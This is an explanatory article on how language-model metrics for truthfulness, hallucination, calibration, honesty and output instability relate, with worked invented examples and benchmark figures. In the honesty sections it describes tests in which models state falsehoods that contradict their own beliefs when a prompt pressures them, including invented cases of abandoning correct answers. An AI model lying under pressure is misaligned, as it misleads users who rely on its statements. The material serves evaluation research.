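# How measures of truthfulness, hallucination, calibration, honesty and output instability in language models relate

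## What the metrics compare: answers, facts, beliefs and stated confidence

Truthfulness is agreement between what a language model says and the facts. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure it as accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Honesty is agreement between what a model states and what it believes, though "believes" needs careful definition here. Output instability is change in a model's answer when someone repeats or rewords a question.

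People often substitute one of these measures for another. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 document from the AI company Anthropic that defined honesty evaluations as tests of whether a model provides accurate and factual information. A model can do better on such a test just by knowing more. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) collects definitions of honesty that range from "does not state what it disbelieves" to a broad term covering truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge. The survey's own definition requires a model to recognise what it knows and express it faithfully. Because usage is so loose, it helps to check which two things any score compares.

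### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. Suppose a model is asked which planet has the most known moons, and it assigns 0.6 to "Saturn", which is correct, 0.3 to "Jupiter" and 0.1 to "Uranus". Over many runs, the answer will be Saturn about six times in ten and wrong the rest of the time, even though the model is the same in every run.

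A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5, the software in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which turns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time.

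In practice, the same prompt often produces different outputs even when sampling randomness is turned off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from an AI company, attributes this mostly to server load. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other requests the server is handling. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds the problem especially marked in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, because a rounding difference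 that affects an early token can change the rest of the chain.

Testers also cannot always choose the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user sets, and lists the same change for the later Claude Sonnet 5. Testers can therefore measure how much these models' repeated answers vary only at the provider's default setting, so a difference in instability between two models may partly reflect a difference in their providers' settings.

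### What a tester can record for one question

Suppose a model is asked which planet has the hottest surface. The fact is that Venus does, but the model answers Mercury, a natural mistake since Mercury is closest to the Sun.

A tester needs a rule for finding the model's answer in its response. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited small open models on several benchmarks and found a fault in their own rule. On a multiple-choice science test, five models had average accuracies between 0.705 and 0.897 under ordinary prompts, but between 0.098 and 0.198 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The rule detected the chosen letter only at the start of the response or of its last line, and rescoring the same responses with a different rule recovered most of the lost accuracy. A model may also abstain, by declining to answer or saying "I don't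 know", which leaves the tester with no answer to compare with the fact.

Confidence is an estimate of the probability that a particular answer is correct. The simplest way to get it is to ask the model, which might answer "Mercury" and then state a confidence of 0.9. Sometimes, though, the reply yields no number to score. With one prompt wording, Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a number from only 0.2% of one model's replies on a sentiment test.

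A tester can also measure confidence without asking the model to state it. With access to the token probabilities, the tester can multiply them along the answer to get the probability of that exact string. This gives long answers low scores because of their length, so researchers often divide the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens. As Li and colleagues note, the result still reflects confidence in a wording more than in a meaning, since "Mercury" and "It's Mercury" are different strings, and some companies do not release token probabilities. A tester can instead ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. These measures can differ from one another and from stated confidence. On a hard ten-option test, the five main models in Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit stated confidence that averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probabilities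 on the same questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that reach different conclusions about which signal is better, and finds that the conclusion can depend on how the signals are compared, even when the answers stay the same.

Repeated answers also show where the rest of the model's probability goes. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word uncertainty only for this spread. Confidence, s(x, a), belongs to a question x and one answer a, while uncertainty, u(x), depends on the whole distribution of answers to x. Suppose two models each put 0.6 on Saturn, but one puts the remaining 0.4 on Jupiter and the other scatters it over dozens of moons and asteroids. The second model has greater uncertainty, even though both give Saturn the same probability.

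Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed, so Ren and colleagues use a working definition. They count a model's answer as its belief if the model gives it when nothing pushes it to deceive, and if the answer is consistent with its responses to related questions. In their example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will also tell a traveller looking for the capital to go to Paris. To test for a belief, they ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.

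Finally, the tester records what the model states under pressure, when the prompt gives it a reason to say something false. For example, the tester might ask for a poster caption for a planetarium that has already advertised Mars as the hottest planet. If the model believes the hottest planet is Mercury, writing "Mars" contradicts its belief, while writing "Mercury" matches its belief despite the pressure but is still wrong. Ren and colleagues leave out prompts that present supposed new evidence for the falsehood, since these might change the model's belief, and the tester could not then tell a lie from a change of mind.

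### Ten invented questions

The table gives a few invented records of this kind for one imaginary model. "Resamples" are five fresh runs of the same neutral question, and the last column shows whether the model's statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answer.

| Question | Answer | Stated confidence | Resamples that agree (of 5) | Contradiction under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | correct | 0.9 | 5 | no |
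| Q2 | correct | 0.9 | 5 | no |
| Q3 | correct | 0.9 | 5 | yes |
| Q4 | correct | 0.9 | 4 | yes |
| Q5 | correct | 0.9 | 5 | no |
| Q6 | correct | 0.6 | 3 | no |
| Q7 | wrong | 0.9 | 5 | no |
| Q8 | wrong | 0.6 | 2 | no |
| Q9 | wrong | 0.6 | 2 | no |
| Q10 | abstains | – | – | – |

Accuracy is 6 out of 10. Q6 can be the question about moons and Q7 the one about the hottest planet. Q7 is a stable, confident misconception, because the model wrongly answers Mercury every time, with a stated confidence of 0.9, even when the planetarium's preferred answer is Mars. On Q3 and Q4, the model has the right answer but abandons it under pressure. Its neutral answers to Q8 and Q9 are closer to guesses, since only two resamples in five agree, which is hardly the consistency that a belief requires.

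### Which pair each metric compares

| Measure | What it takes from the model | What it compares that with |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (as accuracy) | the answer | the fact |
| Hallucination | a claim presented as true | the fact, or a supplied document |
| Calibration | a level of confidence | the share of answers at that level that are correct |
| Discrimination | the ranking of answers by confidence | which answers are correct |
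| Honesty | a statement, often made under pressure | the model's belief |
| Faithful expression of confidence | the confidence its words convey | its internal confidence |
| Output instability | an answer | the model's other answers to the same question |

When a task gives the model a document to work from, hallucination can be judged against the document or against the facts. A summary can faithfully repeat a document's mistake, or it can add a true statement that the document does not support.

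Measures of honesty, faithful expression and output instability do not use the facts, so a tester could score all three on questions to which nobody knows the answer. This is practical, but it also means that none of them can establish by itself that an answer is true. The answer to Q7, for example, passes on honesty and stability but is false. Calibration does use the facts, but only across many answers together. Hu and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated model can still make many errors. Three in ten of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are wrong, and its calibration does not identify which ones.

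The pairs also explain some of the confusion over names. Li and colleagues treat agreement across reworded prompts as evidence of faithful self-expression, and so as part of honesty, while the table classes the same measurement as output instability. One argument for their grouping is that a model that has the relevant knowledge and can express it should do so however the question is worded. But a model's answers may also vary because it lacks that knowledge and is guessing, as on Q8, and it would be odd to call that dishonest.

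### Three senses in which two metrics can be related

Some metrics are related by definition. Every question ends in a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, so for models that never abstain, the error rate is always one minus accuracy. The link between accuracy and calibration can be less obvious. If a model states 0.9 confidence for every answer, its calibration error is the gap between 0.9 and its accuracy. Any gain in accuracy up to 0.9 then improves its calibration, even though its stated confidence has not changed. The scoring rule in Ren and colleagues' benchmark also links instability to honesty. If a model's neutral answers conflict, Ren and colleagues treat it as having no belief and do not count what it says under pressure as a lie. They also find that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so more of these models' answers under pressure can be counted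 as lies.

A relation can instead hold across the questions put to one model. For example, the answers with high stated confidence may tend to be the ones the model gives again when resampled. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model rated its confidence in its own answers, then rated the same answers again in a separate run in which the prompt supplied them. The two sets of ratings correlated at r = 0.63, which is moderate agreement for two measurements of nominally the same quantity. This noise also affects any comparison between stated confidence and another signal.

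The remaining sense is across models. Each model now contributes a single pair of numbers, say its accuracy and its honesty score, and the tester asks whether models that are high on one tend to be high on the other. Researchers usually answer with Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the models on each score and measure how well the two rankings match: +1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and a value near 0 no tendency either way. When no two models tie, the formula is

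ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one score and 2, 1, 3, 4 on the other, the squared differences sum to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Only order matters, so a lead of thirty points counts for no more than a lead of one.

Small samples make the correlation coefficient unreliable. With ten models, it must be at least about 0.65 or at most about −0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. When Karmakar and Chatterjee compared size with sensitivity to prompt wording across ten models, the coefficients ranged from −0.244 to 0.474 over five benchmarks. These results are enough to reject size as a dependable guide to stability among small models, but not enough to show that size and stability are unrelated.

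A correlation across models may not hold across questions, and vice versa. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from human testing. People who respond faster also tend to be more accurate because they have greater ability, but any one person who speeds up makes more mistakes because they are trading accuracy for speed.

The same reversal is easy to construct for language models. Take three invented ones:

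| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Mean confidence overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Within each model, confidence is higher on the correct answers, so it gives some indication of which answers to trust. Across the three models, the ranking by overall confidence is the reverse of the ranking by accuracy (Spearman correlation −1). Someone who chose the model with the highest average confidence would therefore get the least accurate one, though a user of model C could still use its confidence to decide which answers to check first.

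A correlation can also keep the same sign but change in strength between levels of analysis. BLEU scores a machine translation by its overlap in wording with a human one. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that, for translation into English, BLEU scores correlate with human judgements above 0.9 when each data point is a whole translation system, and below 0.5 when each is a single sentence. The suggested reason is that BLEU gives bad output low scores but doesn't separate average output from good. Averaging probably helps too, since errors on individual sentences partly cancel over a large test set. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of such metrics, also finds that their performance depends on the level of analysis. For language models, the practical risk is that people will use a signal validated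 by ranking thirty models to flag individual wrong answers, without testing it for that use.

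## Truthfulness and hallucination scores

An answer is factual if it agrees with the world and faithful if it agrees with a document the model was given. Suppose a user pastes in an old article which says that Jupiter has the most known moons, then asks which planet has the most. The answer "Jupiter" is faithful to the article but wrong, because Saturn has more, and the correct answer, "Saturn", contradicts the article. Which answer is better depends on whether the user wants to know what the article says or which planet actually has the most known moons.

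The word "hallucination" covers both kinds of failure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use it for plausible falsehoods. They follow a common division between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, an intrinsic error because the word is in the prompt. When they asked it to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, an extrinsic error. They also note another common definition, which is text with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Under that definition, a popular myth that appears many times in the training data is not a hallucination when a model repeats it, even though it is a plausible falsehood.

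### TruthfulQA and its multiple-choice versions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), one of the best-known truthfulness tests, has 817 questions that some people get wrong because they believe a popular myth. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. A model trained to imitate human text may answer that you will have seven years of bad luck, because people often write that. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood.

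TruthfulQA tested its first batch of questions on GPT-3, a large model at the time, and dropped the ones GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. That left 437 questions. It then added 380 more, which were written using the experience from the first batch but not tested on the model. Because the questions were chosen to be difficult, a model's score doesn't estimate how often the model is wrong in ordinary use.

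In the main version of the test, the model writes a sentence and a person judges whether it is literally true. Claims that hold only within a tradition, such as those about the personalities of Libras, count as false. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect truthfulness score.

To deal with this, Lin and colleagues score informativeness separately. Their best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A human participant was truthful on 94% and both on 87%. The imaginary model from the first section, with six correct answers, three wrong ones and an abstention, is 70% truthful because the abstention counts as truthful, though its accuracy is 60%.

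Human marking is slow, so Lin and colleagues also trained a smaller GPT-3 model to judge answers. It agreed with the human judgements 90–96% of the time on models whose answers it had not seen in training. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), which extends truthfulness testing beyond English, finds that language models' judgements agree with human judgements more closely than multiple-choice scores do.

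In the original multiple-choice version, the tester looks up the probability that the model gives to each reference answer, without asking it to choose one. The score is the true answers' share of the total. If two true answers have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 and the only false one has 0.03, the score is 0.03/0.06, or 0.5. Another version, called MC1, has one true answer and four or five false ones, and the model gets credit if it gives the true one the highest probability.

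Testers later began to show models all the MC1 options at once and ask them to choose one. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, explain that some of the false options paraphrase one another, so a model can do well by choosing the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a post that helped prompt their revision, shows that a simple decision tree could get 79.6% accuracy on the old format without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues replaced that format with a choice between one true and one false answer. Models' scores on the two formats were very highly correlated, which suggests that few models had been exploiting the flaw. The highest scorers were now often the most capable models, whereas in 2021 larger models had generally done worse.

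The two-option version has a similar weakness. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit from September 2026, found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A simple classifier using six such features, including length and hedging, picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, again without the questions. The audit then removed pairs of answers until these features were almost useless, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. Fourteen open models ranked in much the same order on both sets (Spearman correlation 0.915). The test may therefore still be useful for ranking models, but a score of 69% is hard to interpret because the classifier matched it using only these features.

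### Short-answer tests that record abstentions

Models can't answer "I don't know" on a multiple-choice test. In the version of TruthfulQA where models write their own answers, that response counts as truthful. More recent tests score it separately from correct and incorrect answers.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. An example is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" Wei and colleagues included a question only if two people independently reached the same answer and at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. After another person's check, they estimated that about 3% of the questions or reference answers are faulty.

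A language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that contradicts the reference answer is marked incorrect even if the contradiction is hedged. For a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored is marked incorrect.

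The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a harder test of the same kind. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources to test facts that only an expert would know. The model under test has no search tools and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The grader can also mark an answer partially correct if it is accurate but lacks the right level of detail.

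Small differences in grading rules can change what counts as an error. One SimpleQA question asks for the day, month and year when Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold, and the correct answer is October 23, 2018. The answer "October 2018" would be graded "not attempted" under SimpleQA's written definitions, because it leaves out part of the correct answer without contradicting it, and "partially correct" under Jackson and colleagues' definitions. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on model memory, used SimpleQA with a grading prompt that lists incomplete answers as incorrect, so its error rates may differ from those of other SimpleQA runs even for identical responses.

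A model can also abstain for reasons other than ignorance. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Claude Fable 5, which refuses some scientific questions because of Anthropic's safety policies. When the testing company Vals AI passed the refused questions to another Claude model, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 93%. Counting the refusals as failures reduced it to 56%. Both figures are correct, but the lower one is a poor measure of scientific knowledge.

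### What the denominator does

In the running example, the model gives wrong answers to Q7, Q8 and Q9 and abstains on Q10. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 90%. Testers can report its three errors as three different percentages, depending on which set of questions they divide by.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Result | Published metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | 3/10 | 30% | SimpleQA's "incorrect" |
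| attempted questions | 3/9 | 33% | selective risk, which is one minus SimpleQA's "correct given attempted" |
| questions not answered correctly | 3/4 | 75% | AA-Omniscience's "hallucination rate" |

*Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025), which presents a variant of SimpleQA, also reports incorrect answers as a share of all answers. TruthfulQA's written version uses all questions as its denominator too. AA-Omniscience includes partially correct answers in the denominator of its hallucination rate but does not count them as hallucinations.

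Real results can closely resemble the invented ones. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. It was wrong on the remaining 27%, which is 31% of the questions it attempted and 68% of those it did not answer correctly.

If no answers are partially correct, the three rates depend only on accuracy A and coverage C:

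- wrong, of all questions = C − A
- wrong, of attempted questions = (C − A)/C
- wrong, of questions not answered correctly = (C − A)/(1 − A)

With A = 0.6 and C = 0.9, these formulas give the figures in the table. Under the last formula, which is AA-Omniscience's definition, a model that never abstains (C = 1) has a hallucination rate of 100%, whatever its accuracy. This would be true even if it answered 99 questions correctly and one wrongly.

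Learning something can also raise this rate. Suppose the imaginary model learns the answer to Q10 and nothing else changes. It now has seven correct answers and three wrong ones. Its selective risk falls from 33% to 30%, and the share of all questions it gets wrong stays at 30%, but its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate rises from 75% to 100%. This happens because the rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. That group shrinks as the model learns more, and here it lost its only abstention when Q10 became a correct answer.

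The choice of denominator can also change which model looks best. Wei and colleagues published the share of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers for several models from 2024, so anyone can calculate all the rates (in percent):

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5 | 75 | 20 | 79 | 21 |
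| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 35 | 36 | 56 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 1 | 61 | 61 | 98 |
| o1-preview | 43 | 9 | 48 | 53 | 84 |

Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate as a share of all questions, or of the questions a model did not answer correctly, but the highest as a share of attempted questions. It declined three questions in four and answered about four in five of the rest wrongly. Someone choosing a model to look up facts would probably care more about how often its answers are wrong than how often it declines.

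Jackson and colleagues' launch results show the same problem. Jackson and colleagues describe Claude 4.5 Haiku as having lower knowledge but higher reliability. It had 16% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at high effort had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%. Leaving partial answers aside, these figures imply a selective risk of about 58% for Haiku and 56% for GPT-5. Haiku abstains much more often, but the answers it does give are no more reliable.

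Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) show in *Wrong with Confidence* how this can affect a research finding. They asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in a vague form that left out who or what the question was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models answered 98.3% of the complete questions but only 66.3% of the vague ones, mostly because they asked for clarification instead.

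Selective risk, the share of answers that were wrong, rose from 39.1% to 52.0% when the questions became vague. But the share of all questions that were answered wrongly fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%. By AA-Omniscience's formula, the hallucination rate fell from about 96% to 51%, because the models had almost never abstained on the complete questions. The three results differ because each measure divides the number of wrong answers by a different total. Sadi and colleagues use selective risk as their main measure and report coverage beside it, since a model can achieve a low selective risk by answering few questions.

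### Current scores

Artificial Analysis revised its test in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, leaves out questions that had become too easy, and uses a newer grading model, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so a model that refused every question would score zero. When the original test appeared in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero.

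On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting now leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The listing includes a "default fallback", so some of the answers may come from another model. The gap between the two figures implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, or about 13% of those it attempted if it gave no partial answers. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it guessed wrongly on about 57%.

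Other models have the lowest hallucination rates. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have rates of 4% at particular effort settings, and LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has 8%. A model can get a low rate without knowing much if it abstains, or gives a partial answer, on nearly everything it fails to get right. In the last scores from the original test, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on both accuracy and net score at its release, but only 15th on avoiding hallucinations by this definition.

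These scores can move in different directions even between versions of one model. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. As a result, it gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

Artificial Analysis now scores accuracy and avoiding hallucinations separately in its overall index of model ability, with weights of 10% and 5%. A model that refused every question would get the whole 5% and none of the 10%. Scoring the two separately at least makes this trade-off visible, which a single net score does not. Jackson and colleagues also describe the test as a measure of calibration, but it records whether the model answered, not how confident it was, so testers can't compare confidence with accuracy.

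### Automatic metrics for longer answers

A one-line answer is fairly easy to mark, but a paragraph or a turn of conversation may contain several claims, so researchers have built many automatic metrics to detect hallucinations in these longer responses. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of these metrics.

| Type | How it works |
|---|---|
| Word overlap (such as ROUGE-L) | counts words and phrases that the response shares with a reference answer or source |
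| Similarity of meaning (such as Knowledge-BERTScore) | compares numerical representations of the texts |
| Trained evaluators (UniEval) | use a model trained to rate factual consistency or support from a source |
| Question answering (Q²) | generates questions from the response and compares its answers with those in the source |
| Classifiers and judges (Critic, GPT-4) | decide whether a response is a hallucination |
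| Ensemble | combines five of the other scores |

The comparison used four datasets. FaithDial and Begin contain conversations in which each response should be based on a supplied source. HaluEval has more conversations and some question answering, and TruthfulQA tests whether answers agree with facts. For FaithDial and TruthfulQA, Kulkarni and colleagues generated responses with 37 models from five families, with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters each. They used five decoding methods, which are rules for choosing the next token. Two search for the most probable text, and three draw tokens at random.

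The Begin and HaluEval datasets came with responses and labels, so the metrics could be checked against them. People labelled the responses in Begin, while HaluEval contains hallucinations deliberately generated with ChatGPT. The GPT-4 judge, actually the smaller model GPT-4o mini, had the best average agreement with the labels, at 0.74. The ensemble scored 0.72, and UniEval's consistency evaluator scored 0.50, no better than chance.

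These averages mix two scales. The judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, so its score is a weighted F1, which combines, for each label, the share of its verdicts that are right and the share of cases it finds. The consistency evaluator gives a continuous score, so its 0.50 is an area under a curve. When all three are measured by weighted F1, the averages are 0.74 for the judge, 0.73 for the ensemble and 0.54 for the consistency evaluator. The order is the same, but the ensemble is closer to the judge than in the first set of figures.

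Spearman correlations between metrics meant to measure the same thing were also mostly weak, and the consistency evaluator had a moderate negative correlation with the GPT-4 judge on Begin. Good results on one dataset often did not carry over to another. Critic, a classifier trained on conversations, scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on the three parts of Begin but only 0.49 and 0.53 on the two parts of HaluEval.

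The metrics seemed to agree much better than this on two parts of Begin, where the consistency evaluator and Knowledge-BERTScore were both correct on more than 80% of responses. Kulkarni and colleagues call this apparent success a mirage, because the two metrics labelled almost everything as a hallucination. On the part known as CMU, the consistency evaluator gave that label to 2,949 of 2,950 responses. About 83% of those responses really were hallucinations, so it was right about 83% of the time without distinguishing them from the rest.

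The same skew affects the agreement scores. On CMU, labelling everything a hallucination gives an F1 of about 0.91 for the hallucinations and 0 for the rest, for a weighted average of 0.75. Critic's 0.77 on the same data is only slightly higher. On another part of Begin, drawn from Topical-Chat, labelling everything a hallucination scores 0.74, while the GPT-4 judge scores only 0.71. The judge was still useful there. Its verdicts had a weighted precision of 0.86, compared with 0.68 for the evaluator that flagged nearly everything, but weighted F1 can hide that difference when the data is skewed.

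Abstentions were a problem here too, because the metrics scored them differently. Models in Google's Gemma family often declined to answer. They scored low on Knowledge-BERTScore, since "I don't know" has little in common with the source or reference text. They scored higher with Critic and the GPT-4 judge, since a refusal makes no unsupported claim. Gemma could therefore appear to hallucinate more or less than other models, depending on the metric.

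The judge was also instructed to count a response as a hallucination if it was fully consistent with the reference material but added something to it. This makes sense in a test of faithfulness, since the source does not support the addition. But Kulkarni and colleagues applied the same rule to TruthfulQA, where the addition might well be true. If the reference answer is "Saturn", a model that also correctly mentions Saturn's rings could be marked as hallucinating.

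Two findings were more consistent. Models trained to follow instructions hallucinated less than the same models without that training, according to most of the metrics, including Critic and the GPT-4 judge. Decoding methods that look for the most probable text also generally did better than random ones. The effect of model size was less clear, and larger models did not always score better. Scores differed significantly with size on both FaithDial and TruthfulQA for five of the nine metrics, including the GPT-4 judge, and on only one of the two datasets for the other four, including Critic.

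### What newer work changes

The models and the judge in Kulkarni and colleagues' study are now old, so its 0.74 is weak evidence of how well a current model can detect hallucinations. Testers have moved to newer judges. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grading models in several of its tests in August and reported slightly higher scores with largely unchanged rankings. This suggests that changing the judge can leave comparisons between models largely intact, although it can affect comparisons between scores from different dates.

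Better judges are also used in tests of longer work. In one of Artificial Analysis' newer tests, models produce legal documents, and three judges check each document against its sources. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. The unit being scored is now a whole document, so one material hallucination counts the same as ten.

Other recent work raises doubts about the labels used to test the judges. *Judging by the Cover* applied its six surface features to the question-answering part of HaluEval and separated true answers from hallucinated ones with an AUROC of 0.973, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the information came from answer length. The ensemble in Kulkarni and colleagues' study scored 0.93 on the same data, one of its best results. Because length alone is so informative there, that score is weak evidence that the ensemble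 can recognise a hallucination.

Human labels can be unreliable even when raters agree. In Sadi and colleagues' study, two raters agreed on the correctness of 92.5% of the responses they both marked. But a later audit found that they had often marked requests for clarification as wrong answers, although the written rules classed these as abstentions. Both raters made this mistake on all 19 of the requests they had both seen. The audit changed 247 labels. Without these changes, the models' coverage would have looked higher, and many of their sensible questions would have counted as hallucinations.

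A stronger judge could reduce mistakes in applying a scoring rule, but testers still have to choose the rule. They must decide whether to check answers against the world or a document, how to treat partial answers and true additions, and which denominator to use. "Hallucination rate" therefore refers to several quantities, and two published rates are comparable only if these choices match.

Testers help readers most by publishing the numbers of correct, partially correct, wrong and unattempted answers, from which readers can calculate the rate they need. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer the model has given needs selective risk. A company that wants to know how many false statements its customers will receive needs wrong answers as a share of all questions. The AA-Omniscience rate is more useful to a developer training a model to abstain instead of answering wrongly, as long as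 the developer also tracks accuracy.

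## Calibration and what it leaves out

Counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions do not show whether a model is more confident when it is right. To find out, a tester needs a confidence figure for each answer and a way to score those figures. How the tester obtains and scores them can change the result.

### Ways to obtain a confidence figure

The tester can ask the model for a number, as in the running example, or ask for a phrase and convert it to a number. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) offered models thirteen phrases, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", and converted them using a fixed scale. On this scale, "About Even" is 0.5, "Probably" is 0.7 and "Highly Likely" is 0.9. If a model uses "Probably" for answers that are right 85% of the time, the scale will make it look underconfident.

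Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the request. Xia and colleagues measured this with a robustness score, which is one minus the average standard deviation of the confidence figures, so 1 means no variation. Stated confidence scored 0.986 when they reworded the instruction to answer, and 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. Some cases were extreme. When asked about the element with the symbol Ti, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers under ten versions of the instruction, but stated a confidence of 1.00 for five of them and 0.00 for the other five.

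A tester with access to token probabilities can use the probability of the answer's wording as a measure of the model's confidence. In another method, called P(True), the tester shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. If the next token is "True" with probability 0.72 and "False" with probability 0.08, the confidence is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. This figure measures confidence that the answer is true, so it depends less on how likely the model was to choose that exact wording.

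The tester can also estimate a model's confidence from the agreement among repeated samples. Another language model usually identifies which samples match in meaning. This method assumes that the spread of a model's samples reflects its beliefs.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also train a small classifier to predict from it whether an answer will be correct. One such classifier, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", uses only the activity at the end of the question, before the model has answered. Another, SAPLMA, uses the activity at the end of the answer. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* that many companies now offer their models only through an interface that hides this activity. For those models, testers mostly have to rely on stated confidence or repeated samples.

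### Four scores for the same nine answers

To check calibration, testers usually group answers with similar confidence into bins, then compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. A plot of accuracy against confidence is called a reliability diagram, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

The imaginary model from the first section answered nine questions and abstained on the tenth, which these scores leave out. It stated only two levels of confidence, so each level can be a bin. Five of the six answers with a confidence of 0.9 were correct, an accuracy of 0.833. One of the three with a confidence of 0.6 was correct, an accuracy of 0.333. The model is therefore overconfident by 0.067 at the higher level and by 0.267 at the lower.

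Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b| = (6/9)(0.067) + (3/9)(0.267) = 0.133.

Root-mean-square calibration error (RMSCE) squares the gaps before averaging them, then takes the square root:

RMSCE = √[(6/9)(0.067)² + (3/9)(0.267)²] = 0.163.

Squaring gives more weight to the large gap at the lower confidence level.

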